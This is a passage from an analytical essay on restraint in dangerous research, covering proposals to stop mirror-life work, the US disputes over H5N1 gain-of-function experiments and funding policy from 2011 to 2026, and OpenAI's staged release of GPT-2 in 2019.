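Adamala has said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making a mirror cell agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) wrote in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that they knew of nobody trying to make one. They also reported that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings.

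Scientists and officials continued the discussion at meetings in 2025, including ones at Asilomar, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that sponsors such discussions, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop. The National Academies' 2026 proceedings record no consensus. Some speakers stressed how uncertain the field is and suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism.

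International bodies have mostly issued recommendations. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, The Straits Times reports, but neither body can compel laboratories to comply.

A government can stop research that it funds. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. A footnote in the policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report dangerous work that others fund. But as the policy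 states, stopping privately funded research would need a new law. The policy does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, although a White House office will monitor work that combines biology with AI.

No government had passed a law against mirror life by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous pathogens. He thought the American policy, which covers much more than mirror life, could prove either too loose or too strict in practice.

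### Where to draw the line

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes John Glass, a co-author of the 2024 warning, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than it sounds. Much of the difficulty is that chemists want to keep making mirror molecules.

The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them can last longer. The Straits Times gives the example of etelcalcetide, a medicine for some dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 other approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. None of these medicines can reproduce, and WHO does not consider mirror molecules a focus of concern.

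A ban on the finished organism would hardly affect this chemistry, but it would leave little time to react if someone had nearly made one. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggest monitoring purchases of certain ingredients. They propose no new restrictions on ordinary mirror molecules or on most research into synthetic cells. According to WHO, some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. The Straits Times article favors scrutiny that increases as research comes closer to a self-replicating organism. Scientists had not agreed on any of these proposals by the time they met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026.

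Zhu (2025) made his objection in the *Nature* article *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, which called for people to bridge their differences over the field's benefits and risks. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature because that research could produce medicines. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a pharmaceutical company, thinks the risks are worth considering but said that "we should not restrict research too early", a remark repeated in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

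Both men know the chemistry well, and both may lose out if research is restricted too early. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists will want to protect their own research even if it makes mirror bacteria easier to create, so they want people from outside the field to help set the rules. The two men's objection still counts against a broad moratorium, but much less against a ban on creating mirror bacteria, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them.

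Critics quoted by GMWatch suspect a different motive. They say scientists can look responsible by giving up something hypothetical while avoiding the question of how to regulate dangerous experiments that are already possible. The sacrifice was indeed small for most of the authors, though not for those who gave up a project. But a small sacrifice can still be worthwhile, and restraint usually requires the least sacrifice before anyone has built a company or a weapons programme around a technology.

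### The five questions

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| What did people hold back? | Two kinds of experiment in 1974, then any that lacked suitable containment | Work aimed at creating the organism; the chemistry continues |
| How many others could have done it? | A few laboratories at first, and more as the method spread | Nobody yet |
| Who could enforce the restraint? | Nobody in 1974; NIH, over its grantees, from 1976 | American federal funders since July 2026; nobody worldwide |
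| How long did it hold? | About seven months, though some experiments waited years for looser rules | Since December 2024, but nobody has yet been able to break it by building one |
| What did people do with the time, and what did it cost? | They designed containment and tested the risk; some research came later | They have debated where the line belongs; a few people gave up projects |

### A pause with an exit and a stop without one

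The biologists of 1974 could find out whether they had been too cautious by doing the experiments in secure laboratories. The result of one such experiment, the test of the mouse tumour virus, helped justify looser rules. In their warning about mirror life, Adamala and colleagues also state what would change their minds, but the most informative experiment would be to build the organism, which they want to prevent. They encourage researchers to study how mirror molecules interact with the immune system. Reassuring results might weaken the case for a ban, but they could not show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. A ban may therefore have to last indefinitely, even if mirror organisms would be harmless.

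A permanent stop is also harder to keep than a short pause. Suppose 20 groups can do a forbidden experiment, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of doing it. The chance that at least one does it is about 11% over seven months and 98% over 20 years. With only two capable groups, the 20-year figure falls to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a promise among colleagues may be enough for a short pause and inadequate for a permanent stop, which also requires keeping the number of capable groups small.

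The UN board's brief warns that progress in making mirror parts could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, so more people might try. Cuéllar and colleagues expect building one to take ten years or more, but think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might already shorten that. Few organisations could spend that much without a large funder knowing, so refusals by the main funders could be effective for now. They would be less effective if a single wealthy person could afford the work. Adamala and colleagues want to keep several difficult and expensive steps in the way of anyone who tries, and to review the rules as scientists find new ways to build a mirror organism.

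A society can forgo mirror organisms, which are the danger, and still get most of the benefits from mirror molecules. In that respect, mirror life is easier to give up than most of the technologies that people have tried to stop. Nuclear weapons offered states a military advantage, as Cuéllar and colleagues point out, while mirror bacteria seem to offer almost nothing.

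## The dispute over bird flu experiments since 2011

Unlike mirror bacteria, which nobody has built and few people want, the bird flu experiments were already finished when the argument about them began, and the researchers believed that the results could help prevent a pandemic. Officials therefore had to decide what to do about two completed papers, and later whether to keep funding such research.

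### The warnings before 2011

The mousepox paper of 2001 showed that researchers could accidentally find a way around a vaccine. The next year a group at Stony Brook University in New York reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence. Governments had hoped to control dangerous viruses by locking up samples, but a skilled laboratory could now make a virus from the sequence alone.

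In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other journals agreed in a joint statement that the possible harm from a paper might occasionally outweigh its benefit to society, and that the editor should then ask for changes or refuse to publish it. They did not settle who should receive any details that an author took out.

Later that year a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before anyone carried them out, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. The Fink report also called for a national advisory body, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which can only give advice. The board has up to 25 voting members, from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and publishing.

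### The board changes its mind

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Each group altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They hoped to identify genetic changes that health officials could watch for in wild and farmed birds.

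Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The board reviewed both at the request of American officials, and in December 2011 it advised the journals to publish them without certain details that someone could directly misuse. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the board worried that the details, including the specific genetic changes, would help somebody make a weapon from influenza. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research on these grounds after submission. *Science* replied that its decision would depend on whether the government had a plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

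In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on any work with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that they defended their research as safe and important but wanted time for the public debate. They later extended the pause, and it lasted a year.

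The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together flu researchers, journal representatives and officials in Geneva that February. They favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and check its safety. They also concluded that redacting the papers was not practical.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions. By then, Fouchier had made clear that his altered virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member, later complained that officials had arranged the agenda and the speakers to produce that outcome.

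Dutch officials regarded sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology, which needed a licence under European rules against the spread of weapons. Fouchier thought the rules' exemption for basic research covered him, but he applied under protest and received the licence in April. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

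*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why redaction failed

The board's advice in December to redact details depended on having a private way to share them with the people who needed them, and no such system existed. Officials in countries where H5N1 was killing poultry needed to know which genetic changes to look for, and vaccine researchers wanted the same information.

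A system for sharing the data only with trusted flu laboratories would have needed someone to choose the laboratories, look after the data and punish anyone who passed it on. Neither the journals nor WHO had the authority to do this. The experts in Geneva doubted that anyone could set up such a system soon enough, because so many national and international laws would apply.

American law made it particularly awkward to share the papers only with approved readers. Its export rules exempt research results that scientists publish openly. A manuscript with restricted access might lose that exemption, and the researchers might then need a licence to send it to a foreign laboratory. The government's usual tool for keeping research secret was classification, as President Reagan's 1985 directive had confirmed. But classifying the papers would have shut out most of the foreign laboratories that needed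 them. One paper also came from a Dutch group in Rotterdam, and the American government could not classify that work without the group's help or consent, even though American money had helped to pay for it.

It was also late to start keeping the findings secret, because Fouchier had described his at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had read both drafts. In Bostrom's terms, cutting the genetic changes from the papers would have reduced the data hazard but not the idea hazard. It was already public knowledge that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals, and the dispute had drawn worldwide attention to the subject.

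This does not prove that redaction can never work. The 2013 botulinum report was published without the toxin's sequence, but most other laboratories then could not check it. The board and the journals had failed to solve the same problem a year earlier, and more recent proposals for tiered access to biological data are attempts to solve it in advance.

### From papers to grants

Even perfect redaction would not have reduced the risk of an accident, since two laboratories already had the altered viruses. The government turned to research that had not yet started.

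Shortly after the board's March meeting, the US government issued a policy for reviewing what it called "dual-use research of concern". The board had recommended such a review in 2007. Funding agencies now had to look closely at proposals for research that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and could reasonably be expected to have any of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. An agency could refuse funding if the risks could not be reduced enough.

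Epstein, who worked on biosecurity in the White House while officials wrote some of the later rules, points out that this policy would have caught both H5N1 projects. But he considers it too shallow, because it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as research with much smaller risks.

In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, set a higher standard for funding H5N1 experiments. A panel above the funding agency had to approve each project, which also had to meet seven criteria. For example, the question had to matter greatly to public health, no safer method could be available, and the researchers had to be able to manage the risks.

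Another criterion was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and thinks it is the most important. If a virus would never appear in nature, preparing for it has little value, and the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it.

The debate had also acquired a confusing name, "gain of function." Biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless. In policy debates it came to mean making a pathogen more dangerous, but people never agreed on how much more.

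### Accidents and preparedness

In 2014 American government laboratories reported several safety lapses. Workers had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these incidents involved an enhanced virus, but if the country's best-equipped laboratories made such mistakes with ordinary pathogens, they might also make them with a virus altered to spread more easily.

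A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked laboratories to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits quantitatively and objectively. In work published that year, one of its founders, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had estimated with the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby that a laboratory working on virulent, transmissible flu might have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic in each year of work. Even at the lower figure, if the pandemic killed 10 million people, each year of one laboratory's work would cause 1,000 deaths on average. Fouchier replied that the estimate ignored the special precautions in laboratories like his, and that the true risk was far smaller.

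Fouchier and Kawaoka joined an opposing group, Scientists for Science, which argued that this work was essential and that researchers could do it safely. Its members thought that risks and benefits were hard to assess because research often produces unexpected results. That is a fair objection to a precise-looking calculation, but it also weakens their own case, because an unpredictable benefit is a poor reason to risk millions of deaths.

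The preparedness argument is strongest when the research answers a question that officials can act on. Before 2011, some experts doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals, and the two papers gave governments a reason to take the threat seriously. The list of genetic changes is a less certain benefit, because it helps only if the virus evolves in a similar way in nature and somebody tests enough birds to notice in time. Critics also argued that researchers could learn much of this from safer experiments, which is why the 2013 criteria included whether there were alternatives.

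In October 2014 the government stopped funding research that it could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause applied to every federal agency, so that researchers refused by one could not get funding from another. An agency head could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

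NIH at first stopped 18 projects but soon let 7 of them continue. It eventually stopped 21 in total and granted exceptions to 10. The first list therefore seems to have included work that officials considered too useful to stop.

### A review that saw four projects

The pause gave the government time to commission a risk assessment, hold two public symposia and ask the board for advice. In 2016 the board recommended judging an experiment by what it would produce instead of which pathogen it started with. It said a project should receive extra review if researchers could reasonably expect it to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. This would cover a dangerous virus made from a harmless one that was not on any list of dangerous pathogens.

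Some researchers objected that nobody can know the properties of a new virus before making it. Epstein answers that a rule for deciding whether to do an experiment can't depend on its result. He is right, but the objection shows how much depends on the judgement of whoever reads the proposal.

The health department adopted a framework along these lines in December 2017 and lifted its funding pause. Epstein reports that it reviewed only four proposals over the next seven years. The reviewers approved two projects that had been frozen since 2014, with changes intended to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. The third proposal, from 2019, received money only for the parts that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The reviewers rejected the fourth in 2024.

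Epstein writes that this small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. He compares it with a survey by Gillum and colleagues, who asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 (about 17%) said yes. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same place, and some may have thought the category was broader than it was. If neither explains the gap, most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

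The pandemic that began in Wuhan in 2019 made these definitions a political issue. NIH had paid for research on altered bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to it. NIH did require the researchers to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH says the project could not have produced the virus that causes COVID-19, because the viruses studied were too different from it genetically. According to Epstein, no definitive evidence yet shows whether the pandemic started in a laboratory or with an infected animal.

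At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Both could be right, because Paul used the term for research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for research that required the special review.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House combined the rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens in a single policy, due to take effect a year later. Epstein mainly criticizes the new policy for dropping the "No Blue Sky" principle. Reviewers still had to find that the benefits justified the risk, but they could now approve creating a pathogen that was very unlikely to cause a pandemic unless a laboratory made it.

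On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that effectively ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. Under the order, agencies also had to suspend existing projects until officials had written a replacement policy. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH abandoned its plans for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for the banned work. No other federal agency had given institutions any guidance by 9 May, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

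The replacement took more than 14 months. The United States Government issued the new policy on 20 July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, and Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them were already in the Fink report. Agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such experiments, welcomes the policy and says that it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

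Research that only might produce one of these outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which advises the funding agency. Applicants have to submit a plan for changing the experiment to keep it outside the prohibited category. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve the creation of a dangerous virus if they thought the benefits justified it. Under the new policy, they are supposed to make sure nobody creates one with federal money, although a footnote still allows them to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures.

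NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the flagged projects on hold after the policy was published, until the agency had set its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described any extension of the policy to privately funded research as something for a working group to explore.

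### What the pauses stopped

The voluntary moratorium delayed a small group of experiments by a year, and the 2014 pause delayed some by much longer. The two frozen projects that later won approval did not reach the new reviewers until 2018. Nobody can say what researchers on these projects would have discovered in the meantime, or whether there would have been an accident.

The 2025 order affected more research, some of which had little to do with the original worry about bird flu. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and an NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. At least 22 of the suspended awards concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. Tuberculosis already spreads through the air, but research on how it resists drugs can fall under a broad definition of making a pathogen more dangerous. NIH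 (2025) refused to consider exceptions for projects that met the order's definition, whereas nearly half of the projects stopped after 2014 eventually received one.

In July 2025 ASM, a society of microbiologists, wrote to the director of NIH on behalf of 40 organisations. It argued that the suspensions were slowing work on treatments and diagnostic tests, which left the country more vulnerable to disease (ASM 2025). Its members have an interest in the matter because they depend on such grants, but the tuberculosis awards are good evidence that the suspensions reached well beyond engineered pandemic viruses.

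ASM objects to the 2026 policy too. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among infectious disease and biosafety experts. The United States Government replies that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. The policy's effect will depend largely on how broadly the reviewers interpret the seven outcomes.

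The evidence that the pauses drove research abroad is much weaker. In May 2013 a group in Harbin, China, published experiments on how H5N1 might come to spread between mammals, but it had done them before the 2012 moratorium began, so the work shows only that capable laboratories existed outside the United States and Europe. When the moratorium ended in January 2013, its signatories said the conditions for resuming work had been met in some countries but not yet in others. A researcher with foreign funding could therefore have started earlier than one who relied on NIH.

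### Reviewing the proposal or the paper

A funder can act before anyone has made the virus or learned how to make it. It can ask for a safer design, and researchers have a strong reason to listen because they need the money. An editor sees the work only after the virus exists and perhaps a dozen people know the details. Withholding the paper then may reduce the risk of misuse, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an accident.

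However, reviewers have to guess what proposed research will produce. The NSA read the grant proposal that led to RSA and noticed nothing, and a proposal to control mice would probably not have alarmed anyone. Funders also rely on scientists to recognise when their own work needs review. The survey Epstein cites suggests scientists may often fail to recognise this, or may misunderstand the question.

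Reviewing papers catches more unexpected results than reviewing proposals does, and it can cover work that no government funded. But authors can now post a manuscript online without an editor's approval. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study of an altered coronavirus. The public argument over whether the experiment should have had extra review beforehand began only after the study was online. The researchers denied that it qualified for such review.

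The 2026 policy adds checks during the research. Scientists must stop at once if their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of applicants' declarations that their projects are not covered. The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review. But an information hazard now counts among the harms that can make research ineligible for funding, so the question the board faced in 2011, when two papers were already finished, should come up before the work starts.

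### The five questions

At first, details of two papers were withheld, and the researchers suspended further experiments. Since 2014, the government has restricted such research mainly by withholding funding. It has never had general authority over the same research when others fund it.

Two groups reached similar results at about the same time, so withholding one group's results would have achieved little. More laboratories can do such work than the handful that could do recombinant DNA experiments when biologists paused them before the Asilomar conference, though the number is uncertain.

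The board could not enforce its advice, and the moratorium was voluntary. The Dutch government could have refused a licence. American funders had the most effective power, which extended to the foreign laboratories they funded, including Fouchier's.

Kawaoka's paper appeared a little over four months after the board first advised redaction, and Fouchier's appeared after six months. The voluntary moratorium lasted a year, and the health department's funding pause lasted just over three years. The projects that NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 were still on hold a year later.

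People used the months-long pause in 2012 to revise the papers and argue about access, but did not build a way to share the details safely. They used the longer pause after 2014 to write a better definition of the research that worried them, and reviewed four projects under it. Nobody can know whether the pauses prevented an accident. The known harm is mostly delayed research, including work on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year.

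## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI had to decide how much of a finished result to publish, much as American officials had with the bird flu papers in 2011. This time the researchers raised the problem themselves, and they were worried about fake text.

GPT-2 is now outdated. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, reproduced it in 24 hours for $672, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The staged release still matters because an AI laboratory publicly held back a model for fear of misuse, and other groups then had to decide whether to do the same.

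### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality pages, it chose ones that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. If someone typed an opening sentence, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes made factual errors such as describing fires burning under water.

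OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced on 14 February that the laboratory would not release the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It withheld the weights, dataset and training code, and published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it.

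In Bostrom's terms, the staged release held back a data hazard but not the idea hazard. Anyone who read the paper learned that a larger model and more text were enough to produce these abilities. Shevlane and Dafoe thought many groups could rebuild the model from the paper, but very few outside AI research could have had the original insight. For a capable team, the idea OpenAI published was therefore more valuable than the model it held back.

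OpenAI never expected the restriction to last. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, and it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing down AI as a whole.

Some researchers welcomed OpenAI's caution, but others were scornful. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that Zachary Lipton, for example, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. The press later described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), which was much more certain than OpenAI's own wording.

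### From the small model to the full one

In May OpenAI adopted staged release as its plan for the rest of the year. The table lists the steps and the one release of a full-size model that OpenAI did not control.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Who released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | 23% | OpenAI |
| August | 774 million | 50% | OpenAI |
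| Late August | about 1.5 billion | 100% | Two students at Brown University |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | OpenAI |

OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers under a legal agreement. Groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied how convincing GPT-2's text was, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how easily software could detect its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the experiment, explains that OpenAI spaced out the releases to allow time to weigh the risks and benefits as the models grew.

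OpenAI also timed its releases by what others could do. When it released the 355-million-parameter version, it judged that many groups could already train a similarly capable model.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of people in one group of the Cornell study found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. But a person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might, so the 72% measures what a human and the model could do together.

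In a later survey, readers rated the credibility of text from three versions on a scale of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This is a sensible way to judge a single step, but a developer who always compares the next model with the last one released can end up with a far more capable model without any single step looking dangerous.

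Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI judged too inaccurate to use alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flags will be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten flags will be wrong.

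The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model. They trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism), and it then produced propaganda for each. OpenAI looked for misuse outside research and found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no evidence that anybody had written code or instructions for doing so. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. A developer cannot watch what people do with downloaded weights. Meanwhile, programmers had used the released versions to complete code and correct grammar.

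### Two students rebuild the model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. The start-up Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model, and AI21 Labs released only a version the size of OpenAI's medium one. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody could have stopped any of these groups from publishing, so for about six months only reputation and persuasion upheld a norm that OpenAI had just invented.

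Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, nearly undermined the staged release. He had already posted a model slightly larger than OpenAI's medium one, and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he announced that he would publish his own full-size version on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind before that date.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their own replication of GPT-2 in late August, within days of OpenAI's third release. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explained that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. They had no previous experience with language models, but their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

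They rebuilt the dataset by collecting well-rated links from Reddit, as OpenAI had described, and guessed at the filtering, which OpenAI had not explained. They adapted their training code from that of another model, Grover, which had been published, and used the program for breaking text into fragments that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI and Grover's developers had each published something they considered safe, and together these pieces covered much of what OpenAI was withholding.

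The students' belief that an overwhelming number of people could do what they had done goes further than their evidence. Google had provided the computing, and their co-authors included two more experienced Brown researchers, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. A spam gang would have had to find $50,000 and someone who could adapt the code.

The students could have shown that replicating the model was easy by publishing their costs and test results, without releasing the weights. Posting the weights gave the model to everyone who could not have trained it, the people OpenAI's restriction had actually kept out. One such release was enough to undo the restraint of all the other groups. The students needed a further reason to post the weights, and the one they gave was defence.

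### Building a fake news generator to catch fake news

They took this argument largely from the team behind Grover. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had built Grover to write fake news, so that they could study what a malicious user would do and learn to detect the results. The Grover team published the code, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later.

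According to Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed the lead author, Rowan Zellers, the team believed that attackers could easily build their own generator anyway, that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a poor form of security. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own text.

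OpenAI's tests partly support him. A detector became more accurate and more robust when OpenAI trained it on text from larger models, so defenders did need large models' output, but not necessarily the weights. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2, including the ones it was withholding. Its 95% detector was built on RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, rather than on GPT-2. The Brown students did help the defence, but through their copy of the dataset. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) recounts that RoBERTa's developers trained the model partly on that copy.

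Samples are of limited use to defenders because further training changes a model's style and makes its text harder to detect. To prepare for that, defenders have to retrain the model themselves, which requires the weights. OpenAI therefore lent the weights to the Texas researchers, who were studying this problem, but that arrangement helps only the defenders the developer has chosen.

Detectors can also help attackers. The Grover team found that if someone used a detector to filter a generator's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. OpenAI published its own detector knowing that it would help people evade detection.

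Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders in such cases are often companies like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are the most likely to work out an attack for themselves. If so, publication helps them less than it helps a small-time fraudster. Fact-checkers and local newspapers have no such researchers, but they may struggle to use a model's weights even if these are published.

### Both sides borrow from computer security

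OpenAI had called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. But Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, whereas OpenAI was waiting many months. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full that September, he accepted that they could be dangerous but argued that the danger was a reason for more openness, as in information security.

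The comparison with software flaws supports neither side. A month of silence gives a software maker time to write a patch, but GPT-2's text could deceive people because they assume a fluent paragraph has a human author, and Shevlane and Dafoe think nobody can patch social habits like that one. Gokaslan's month was therefore the wrong standard, but OpenAI could not show that nine months was right, since nobody knew what would count as a repair.

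OpenAI's staged release also differed from staged disclosure in security. A security researcher gives the full details to the party that can fix the problem, whereas OpenAI gave everyone a weaker model and then a stronger one. Sharing the model with universities was closer to the security practice, but those researchers could only study the problem, not fix it.

Some people suggested warning the public that text might be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this leaves readers to judge what is real without a good way to do so, and may make them distrust true reports as well. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant share of cases. They don't claim to have shown this for GPT-2.

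### Did the delay achieve anything?

The harm that OpenAI feared was slow to appear. GPT-2 may have been too incoherent to be useful to criminals, the delay may have prevented some misuse, or people may have misused the model without anyone noticing. The first explanation seems the most likely, because half-size and then full-size versions were freely available from August and OpenAI had still found no real misuse by November. OpenAI also thought that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once the output became more reliable.

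The restriction kept very little from the public after August. By then, anyone who wanted to deceive people had access to a model that readers found almost as credible as the full one. If the policy protected anybody, it did so mainly between February and August, when the public had no version much larger than the 355-million-parameter one. Nobody measured whether a model with a credibility score of 6.9 would have let a fraudster do anything that a model with a score of 6.1 did not.

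Many defenders of the staged release praised it as practice for future releases. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create some. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, approved of the gradual release but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

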